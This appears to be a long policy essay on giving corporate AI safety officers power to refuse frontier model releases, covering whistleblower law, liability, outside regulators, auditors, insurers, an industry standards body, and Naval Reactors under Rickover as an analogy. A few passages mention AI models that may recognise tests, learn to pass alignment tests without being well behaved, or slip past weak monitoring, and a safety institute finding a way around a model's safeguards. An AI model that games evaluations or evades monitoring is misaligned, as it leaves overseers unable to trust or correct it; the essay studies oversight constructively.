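SB 53 offers protection to a safety officer who loses an argument inside the company and wants to take it outside. The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which plainly includes a safety officer. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

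The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses.

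California's AI law has gaps. Late amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credited the law with giving employees a secure channel and protecting internal reports.

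The bigger gap for a safety officer is that SB 53 protects reporting a danger but not refusing to approve a model. A written refusal that explained the danger to the chief executive would probably count as a report. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, which might help if the company's framework required the officer's approval. But an officer who refused to approve a risky but legal model would depend on a court treating the refusal as a report.

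The Illinois bill repeats much of California's section but not its burden-of-proof rule. New York's amendments deleted a section that had covered contractors and corporate officers, so staff there depend on the state's general employment law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It makes the employer justify any retaliation, and it protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public. It is unclear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

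### Whom the law should name

Holding only the safety lead legally answerable at OpenAI today would be unfair and would do little good. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, so its chair could be punished for a release they may have opposed. Holding only the Responsible Scaling Officer answerable at Anthropic would be somewhat fairer, but that officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, who would be left out.

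Naming the chief executive alone fits how these companies work now, because the chief executive controls the schedule, the budget and the safety officer's job. But naming only the chief executive weakens the officer's best argument. When the officer says "you would be breaking the law", the decision stays with someone who may be happy to take the chance. Chief executives of frontier AI companies are used to large risks and can afford excellent lawyers. They could also point to the officer's approval as proof that they had been careful, much as Scrushy pointed to his subordinates.

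It would be better to name both the safety officer and the chief executive, for different acts. The officer would answer for approvals, waivers and the adequacy of the tests behind them. The chief executive would answer for overriding or bypassing the officer, for withholding computing power or information, and for retaliation. A research lead would answer for giving the officer false results.

Suppose the officer asks for two more weeks of tests, the chief executive refuses to supply the chips, and the company releases the model, which causes harm. If the officer refused to sign, only the chief executive is liable. If the officer signed, both are liable, because an officer who had the power to refuse can't use a lack of evidence as an excuse for approving. This rule is harsh, but without it the officer would have the power to refuse and no duty to use it.

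A written division of responsibility, like the British one, would keep the two from blaming each other. It would have to describe who really decides, and a regulator would have to check that the description was accurate.

### Would the officer still take the blame?

Even a well-written law may punish the safety officer who signed an approval more severely than the chief executive who pushed for it, because the approval is a dated document, while the pressure may have consisted of a few conversations and a tight schedule. In 2007 the president, chief medical officer and top lawyer of the company that made OxyContin pleaded guilty to misdemeanors under the *Park* doctrine. The medical officer's and lawyer's jobs were partly to keep the company out of trouble.

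The conviction of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, is another warning. In 2022 a jury found him guilty of concealing a data breach from federal investigators, and he received probation. The judge asked why prosecutors hadn't also charged Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time. Sullivan wasn't purely a scapegoat, since he was convicted for the cover-up and not for the breach. But people in similar jobs could reasonably conclude that they faced more legal risk than their bosses did.

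The best reply is that an officer without power can be made a scapegoat with or without a liability law. xAI's risk owners already face this danger. A law that let officers defend themselves by showing they lacked power would improve their position, because the company would have to give them real authority before they could be held liable.

The company should keep a record of every refusal, every request for tests or chips, and every instruction from above, in a place where management can't delete it. It should also pay for the officer's legal defense, even after a dismissal, because otherwise it could outspend a former employee whom it wanted to blame. But it should not pay the officer's fine. The FCA forbids firms to pay their employees' fines, since the penalty would then be just another business expense.

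The order of the reforms matters too. If a legislature imposed liability before the company gave its officer the power to refuse, cautious people would leave the job, and the company could fill it with someone who didn't understand the risk or expected never to be caught. If the power to refuse came first, the worst result would be a careless officer.

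## What could stand in for the state behind a private safety authority

An officer's refusal has little effect unless a backer outside the company can enforce it. For the director of Naval Reactors, that backer is Congress. Before Congress wrote the director's powers into law, it protected Rickover personally, for reasons that had little to do with safety.

### How Congress protected Rickover

In 1951 and 1952, Navy selection boards passed over Captain Rickover for promotion to admiral. Navy rules would have forced him to retire in 1953, before his first submarine went to sea. His supporters in Congress objected, and the Senate Armed Services Committee held up the Navy's other promotions. The Navy secretary then told a new board to choose an engineer with experience in nuclear propulsion, a description that fit almost nobody else. Rickover became a rear admiral in the summer of 1953.

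Congress supported Rickover for almost three more decades. He reached the normal retirement age in the 1960s but stayed on through repeated two-year extensions. Congressional committees also paid for nuclear ships the Pentagon hadn't asked for. Rickover testified often, so legislators heard about the program from him as well as from the admirals he annoyed.

By 1981 Rickover had fewer powerful friends, because Congress had abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, where he had some of his closest allies, in 1977. John Lehman, the Navy secretary, persuaded President Reagan not to extend Rickover's service again. There was a reasonable case for this, since Rickover was 81 and a new submarine had briefly gone out of control that summer during a trial he was directing.

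Rickover delivered the nuclear submarines that Congress wanted. An AI safety officer who refuses to approve a model has no such product to offer, so the officer needs a backer who values the refusal itself.

### Four tests for a backer

Rickover's history suggests four tests:

1. Speed. The backer can act within days. Congress had months to save Rickover, but a chief executive can release a model in an afternoon.
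2. Evidence. The backer sees the test results and the officer's reasons before management has edited them.
3. Independence. The company can't dismiss the backer or cut off its money.
4. Motive. The backer wants safety enough to bear the cost of a delay, in money, votes or blame.

Suppose a safety officer has refused to sign off on a finished model, and the chief executive orders staff to release it the next morning. What could each of the officer's possible backers do that night?

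### A regulator created by statute

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create the most direct legal power to stop the release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without notice if the danger was too close to allow any. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new finding.

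The largest developers would also have to hire a private, government-licensed auditor who could see unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. In the example, the officer could call the auditor, who could call the Secretary, and an order could arrive before morning, but it would come too late if the auditor took the full three days.

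The bigger problem is the burden of proof. Inside the company, the officer can refuse because nobody has shown that the model is safe. At a hearing on the order, the Secretary would have to justify it by showing a present or impending risk of, for example, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the officer refused because the tests were inconclusive, the Secretary might have no evidence of such a risk.

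The fine for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day, half the daily cost of delay in the earlier example of a disputed hold. Willful violations would also be a crime, which would probably worry a chief executive more than the fine.

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) fits a safety officer better. A standing team of federal examiners would watch each developer, much as the Federal Reserve watches the largest banks, so the examiners might already know about the officer's refusal. An emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. ARI also wants work to stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. If that rule covered disputes inside a company, the officer's refusal would itself trigger a legally required halt.

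OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government much less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, though a critical report would embarrass the company's chief executive. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. The think tank Third Way would instead have CAISI decide whether a model is safe to release.

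### The case against political control

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) notes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, the Treasury wants an industry body that reports to one of its officials, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet department. Gadinis objects that the president could fire the person in charge of any of these at will.

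This is a serious objection, and it also applies to Naval Reactors, whose director is no safer from a determined president. But a president rarely gains anything by overruling an engineer about a reactor, whereas overruling an AI regulator could please some of the country's most valuable companies. A court can check a regulator who blocks too much, as both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan provide, but it's much harder to make a reluctant regulator act.

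### Where the federal proposals stand

Congress had apparently enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills expire if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors then have to start again.

The FRONTIER Act has a reasonable chance of returning because it has sponsors in both parties and OpenAI's support. The AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The two bills conflict because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model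 over an imminent catastrophic risk.

Democrats, who take control of both chambers of Congress in January, are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### Officials who limit releases directly

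The US government has already stopped models without any new law. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), the government gave no specific details of its security concern. By about midnight in Washington, ABC News was reporting in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that the company had complied. Anthropic disabled the models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

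Two weeks later, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Only about 20 partners had access until the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in early July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

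Officials can therefore easily act fast enough. An officer who knew the right person in Washington might get the release stopped overnight, but couldn't count on it, because there are no published criteria for what officials will stop. Even the 30-day limit on voluntary government review was negotiated, with some industry officials pushing for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

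Officials may also lack the expertise to judge the officer's evidence. Hyperdimensional said in June that the administration had dismissed CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and that the staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under a stop-work order. Its author was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in fewer restrictions. But ARI, which wants stricter regulation, also complains that the administration blocks releases on "unspecified criteria".

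An official with the informal power to stop a release without giving reasons can also press a company to release something its safety officer has refused to approve, perhaps because the military wants it.

### Attorneys general and trusts

A state attorney general doesn't work for the company or the president. But on the night of the override, the attorney general would have to find a judge and persuade them with technical evidence that the office probably doesn't have. With OpenAI, California could enforce its memorandum with the company as a contract. With other companies, the state would have to argue that the company was breaking its own published safety framework.

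Congress could make it easier or harder for states to back a private auditor's findings. Under an earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an auditor had found too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Under the FRONTIER Act, participating states could seek fines for reporting and auditing violations, but only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order. The act would also stop states from adding their own requirements on auditing, transparency and incident reporting.

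A trust or foundation can act faster if it has direct power over releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could order a halt the same night if someone told its members. Anthropic's Trust, which has to act through directors, would probably be too late. The committee would be more credible if the OpenAI Foundation had a fixed endowment instead of shares in the company.

### Independent auditors

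Outside auditors already get considerable access. Gadinis reports that METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four companies for a month this spring, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards before its release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Dario Amodei has called for giving outside teams "employee-like access" to check safety practices.

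An auditor working inside the company would be best placed to observe an override, and might be the only outsider to know about it the night it happened, but couldn't stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty on companies to fix what the testers find.

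The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who often sides with the safety officer may lose the contract. As a partial remedy, ARI proposes giving each developer two auditors for every kind of risk, one of them assigned by the government, once there are enough accredited auditors.

Gadinis would go further and copy the body that set international accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a professional club and became independent in 2001, after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. Its members then worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. This is a good model for writing standards, but independence took 28 years, and an accounting board doesn't need to be available for emergencies at any hour.

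### Insurers and the nuclear power industry

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, to police one another. INPO sends teams of engineers, some on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant, and it shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. The companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

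INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who described the case in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it.

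INPO also had advantages that an AI equivalent would lack. Most electric companies at the time were regional monopolies, so they didn't gain customers when another company's plant had trouble. Federal law can also require every reactor owner to pay well over $100 million per reactor after a serious accident at any plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and have no similar arrangement for sharing the cost of a disaster.

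An insurer could protect an AI safety officer by writing an exclusion into the company's policy. If the company released a model over the officer's refusal, it would lose coverage for any harm the model caused. The exclusion would take effect immediately, without anyone having to decide to apply it.

Insurance would probably have little effect, however. Suppose the policy covers up to $1 billion, and the model has a 2% chance of causing the $100 billion disaster in the earlier example. Losing the coverage would cost the company $20 million on average, but holding the model for 30 days would cost $600 million, so the chief executive would release it. Insurance would matter much more if the law required coverage close to the size of the possible harm, but probably no insurer would sell that much.

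### A large government customer

Governments could refuse to buy from a company that overrides its safety officer. OpenAI's blueprint proposes a milder rule, that federal agencies not use frontier AI systems without a recognized safety evaluation. Hyperdimensional suggests that agencies could buy only from certified companies, and says large private customers would probably avoid uncertified ones too.

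A contract could automatically stop the agency's payments for the company's services as soon as the company released a model the officer had refused. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $183 million a day, losing a customer that provided 5% of sales would cost about $9 million a day. The customer would have to stay away for 66 days before the override cost as much as the $600 million delay.

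A government that depended on the company's models might not stay away that long. It may also want the new model more than anyone else does. Naval Reactors avoids this problem because it writes the requirements for what it buys and rejects anything that fails them, but it had decades to build the expertise to do that.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own safety body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of operating in the US, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two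 on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. They now plan to go ahead without the government and hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the working group hadn't decided whether the body would test models itself.

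Without government oversight, the Standards Authority would lack the main source of FINRA's power. The SEC supervises FINRA, and US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. An AI company could presumably leave the Standards Authority and keep operating. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September. On the night of the override, it might only be able to announce that the company had broken a standard.

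Critics also doubt the body's motives. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, the former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler argues that the companies need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest.

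There is still a good case for the body. The companies have most of the expertise, and INPO shows that an industry group can be demanding. The members would also have a selfish reason to be strict, since a delay at one company helps its competitors. But each member might be lenient with the others in the hope of similar treatment. If they did block a rival's model, they could face an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI's blueprint asks the government for legal certainty that developers may work together on safety.

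| Backer | Can it act within days? | Does it see the evidence? | Is it safe from dismissal by the company? | Would it bear the cost of a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator under the FRONTIER Act | Yes | Mostly through auditors | Yes | Depends on the president |
| Officials acting informally | Yes, within hours | Only what they ask for | Yes | Unpredictable |
| State attorney general | Perhaps, through a court | Rarely in time | Yes | Probably |
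| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes | If someone tells it | Mostly | Partly: the Foundation owns shares |
| Anthropic's Trust | Probably not | Partly | Uncertain | Probably |
| Independent auditor | It can report, but not stop a release | Yes | Only if the government assigns it | Only if its income is secure |
| Insurer | Yes, through an exclusion | Partly | No, the company can change insurers | Only up to the policy limit |
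| Government customer | Yes, through a contract | Partly | Mostly | Not if it needs the model |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unknown | Undecided | No, its members fund it | Doubtful |

### Giving a slow backer time to act

A company could help its slower backers pass the speed test by promising that no override of the officer's refusal takes effect for 14 days. On the first day, its systems would automatically send the written refusal to the board committee, the auditor and the attorney general. The delay would give the attorney general time to hire experts and the committee time to question both sides.

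At $20 million a day, the 14-day wait would cost $280 million each time the chief executive overrode the officer. That is expensive if the officer is wrong, but it would discourage casual overrides. The company should put the rule in its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, and apply the same wait to any change in the rule.

A 14-day waiting period doesn't give anyone a motive to intervene. When it ends, someone outside the company still has to accept the blame for stopping a product that millions of people may want.

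## What an authority nobody can overrule may cost

The protections that stop a reckless chief executive from removing a careful safety officer would also protect an officer who is wrong. Rickover's critics think he used his three decades in charge to win arguments that had little to do with reactor safety.

### Rickover's reach beyond reactors

In the late 1960s, Navy designers were working on a new attack submarine called CONFORM. Rickover wanted a faster one with a much more powerful reactor. His allies in Congress backed him, and the Navy dropped CONFORM and built the Los Angeles class. The new propulsion plant was so heavy that the designers had to save weight on the hull. As a result, the submarines could dive to only about 950 feet, compared with 1,300 for the previous class. Norman Polmar and Kenneth Moore criticize Rickover's hold over submarine design in their 2004 history *Cold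 War Submarines*.

The Navy eventually bought 62 of these submarines, so Rickover may have been right about speed. But the people who fight in submarines should decide how to trade speed against depth, not a reactor office. Rickover also opposed diesel submarines, which are cheaper and can be very quiet, and the US Navy hasn't commissioned one for combat since 1959. He chose the officers for nuclear ships, so younger officers who disagreed with him had good reason not to say so.

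Rickover's judgment on reactors looks better. He tried a sodium-cooled reactor on the submarine Seawolf and replaced it with a water-cooled one after it developed leaks. The Soviet Navy persisted with liquid-metal cooling, and a reactor accident on its submarine K-27 killed nine sailors in 1968.

An AI safety officer's authority should therefore cover only catastrophic risks. That limit would be hard to maintain, because whoever writes the safety requirements also influences the design. For example, a rule that people must be able to read a model's reasoning could exclude a safer kind of model that nobody has built yet.

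Rickover's power also led to a scandal over gifts. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* (1985) covers a Navy report that listed $68,703 worth of gifts from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat shipyard built submarines. The gifts included diamond earrings, a jade pendant and $1,871 for cleaning his suits, and he had demanded some of them. According to Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep*, the company's executives saw such favors as part of the cost of doing business.

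The gifts don't seem to have won General Dynamics much favor. Diane Sawyer's *"60 Minutes" Interview* notes that Rickover accused the company of trying to cheat the government. John Lehman, the Navy secretary who censured him, had also pushed him out of his job, so Lehman wasn't a neutral judge. But the gifts went on for 16 years, and the censure came three years after Rickover retired. A research team that needs an AI safety officer's approval would be in much the same position as General Dynamics, and it could offer computing power or credit on a prestigious paper instead of jewelry. The officer should have to follow the same rules on gifts and expenses as everyone else, and the board's auditors should check that this happens.

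### Checks that leave the power to refuse intact

A fixed term is the simplest check. An eight-year limit would have ended Rickover's tenure in 1957, two years after Nautilus first went to sea, and someone else would have handled the dispute over the Los Angeles class. The Navy might have lost the person who made the program work, but it has since found capable successors.

Requiring written reasons would make it harder for an officer to refuse a model out of habit or dislike. The officer would have to state which requirement the model fails, the evidence for this, and what the company could do about it. Outside experts could then review the decision, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new classes of naval reactor. They could not reverse a refusal, but they could tell the board whether the officer's standards made sense, which would help it choose a successor.

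There should also be a narrow appeal to a body outside line management. The body would check whether the officer stayed within the charter and addressed the main evidence, but it would not reassess the risk.

These checks matter because a mistaken refusal can hurt people too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, an officer who blocked good models for years could cause many deaths, and nobody could identify the victims. But a 30-day hold on one company's model would rarely do so, especially if scientists could use a competitor's model in the meantime.

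### Judging a model without settled methods

A reactor engineer can calculate how much heat the fuel can give off before the cooling water stops carrying it away properly. The engineer can then test the calculation on a mock-up and set the operating limit well below the danger point. Even people who disagree about the right margin agree on what they are measuring.

No comparable calculation exists for whether an AI model will turn against its developers. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, that rests on eight main claims. Many of them state a probability in words, such as the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The section concedes that models may recognize tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review in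 which Claude, Anthropic's own AI, evaluates the assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this section for METR, the independent evaluator, in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

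The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but redacted nothing. Still, an officer who had to decide in July would have faced the same difficulty. Approval was probably right, but the best reason for it weakens as models become more capable.

METR has reached similar conclusions about AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An officer bound by a rule tied to that threshold might have had to stop work on models that METR considered low-risk.

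The problem extends beyond one company's reports. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is so new that companies don't yet make claims precise enough to verify. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests is well behaved or has only learned to pass them. Cotra helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so she knows how hard such evidence is to collect.

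### Whether uncertainty favors a veto

Opponents of a strong veto could argue that an officer without settled methods has no special claim to decide. The director of Naval Reactors can refuse a reactor on the basis of physics, but an AI safety officer may have little more than an educated guess. If nobody at the company can overrule that guess, the safety standard could depend on one person's temperament.

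But the chief executive would be guessing too, and has more to gain from guessing that the model is safe. An officer may be biased toward blocking it, because people will blame the officer if an approved model does harm but may never learn that a blocked one was harmless. The officer's bias is usually less dangerous, since a company can release a delayed model later but can't undo a catastrophe.

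How long a hold should last depends on whether waiting will produce better evidence. In the earlier invented example, each day of delay cost $20 million and a disaster would do $100 billion of harm. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a flaw that adds two percentage points to the risk of disaster, and that 30 days of work would remove any such flaw. The work would prevent $1 billion of harm on average and cost $600 million in delay, so the officer should order it.

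Now suppose five days of tests, costing $100 million, would reveal whether the flaw exists. If it doesn't, the company loses only the $100 million. If it does, the company spends $700 million in all to prevent $2 billion of expected harm, a gain of $1.3 billion. The average gain from testing first is $600 million, compared with $400 million from ordering the work immediately.

Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to let the officer hold a model during an investigation, but a weaker reason to let the officer refuse it indefinitely, particularly if no available test could settle the question. The officer should be able to refuse, but should have to state what evidence would change the decision. If that evidence doesn't exist yet, the company has a reason to fund research to produce it.

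### If competitors keep going

A correct refusal could still do harm if a less careful company took the lead. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

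Anthropic has therefore made its promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their overall protection. It also promises "a significant effort" to match any single better safeguard it could adopt at a similar cost, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

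None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but an officer can't enforce that. The gap matters now because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, and it would struggle to show a clear lead with OpenAI and Google so close behind.

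GovAI partly defends the change. A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. A veto could have the same effect, since staff who know that a bad result will stop the project may avoid looking for one.

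But GovAI also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It points out that a pause could credibly signal danger and might prompt the collective action that Anthropic says is missing.

Other critics doubt the company's motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that a company has far more influence over its rivals' safety practices if it is at the frontier. He may well be right, but a company in second place could say that it has to catch up for the same reason, and one in fifth place could say that its own pause would make no difference.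 Since every company could use an argument of this kind to avoid stopping, it can't be enough to justify overruling a safety officer.

Amodei also thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing the race. They disagree partly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland expects this to require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China.

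A safety officer's holds would usually last weeks. Suppose a hold cuts the company's own contribution to the risk of disaster by one percentage point, but adds four points to the overall risk if it lets a careless competitor take the lead. The hold then makes the world more dangerous only if the chance of losing the lead that way is more than 25%. A 30-day hold probably doesn't carry that much risk, but a year's pause might. Blocking only a public release also sets a company back less technically, because its research can continue, though the lost revenue may eventually slow it.

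The events of 2026 give some support to short holds, because they show that careful companies don't always get left behind when they slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably when Amodei called for a slower pace. But it is easier to respond favorably than to slow down, and these companies were worried by their own incidents as well as by one another's.

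Naval Reactors never had to worry about a company offering the Navy the same ships sooner with fewer safety checks, but it did have a military rival. The Soviet Navy built nuclear submarines quickly and had serious reactor accidents, including one on K-19 in 1961, but the US kept its own standards. Those accidents mostly hurt Soviet sailors, while a careless AI company could harm people everywhere. The Navy's example shows that a country can stay competitive without copying a rival's recklessness, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's argument.

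The best answer for a single company is to keep competition out of the officer's decision. The officer would judge only how dangerous the model is, and managers who wanted to proceed because of a competitor would have to persuade the board committee in writing. The committee, not line management, could then override the officer, and everyone involved would know that the model had failed the officer's test. Anthropic already sends some decisions of this kind to its board and Trust.

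A rule binding every developer would remove much of the problem. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, compared the current situation to driving a car with no brake pedal. An officer at one company can at most slow that company, so a strong officer complements shared standards or regulation but can't replace them.

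### When approval makes people less careful

An approval from a powerful officer could persuade directors, customers and the public to stop asking questions. How much it should reassure them depends on what share of unsafe models the officer catches. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe and the officer approves all the safe ones. An approved model then has about a 5% chance of being unsafe if the officer catches half of the unsafe models, and about a 9% chance if the officer catches only a tenth. People outside the process can't tell from the approval which kind of officer gave it. If the company relaxes its other precautions because of the approval, an officer who catches only a tenth could leave everyone worse off.

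Outsiders may not be able to tell the two officers apart. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern about helping other developers, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's interpretation. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

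Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks an evaluator in this position could do more harm than good. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges goes too far in suggesting the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic. But the same objection would apply more strongly to an officer on Anthropic's payroll.

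Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. A safety officer could likewise publish a short statement with each approval, giving the main reason for thinking the model safe, listing what nobody had tested, and describing any serious dissent. In July 2026, an officer might have written that the models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that the safeguards alone did not justify confidence. A company's lawyers would hate to see that published about a product it was selling, but customers and regulators would learn much more from it than from a signature alone.
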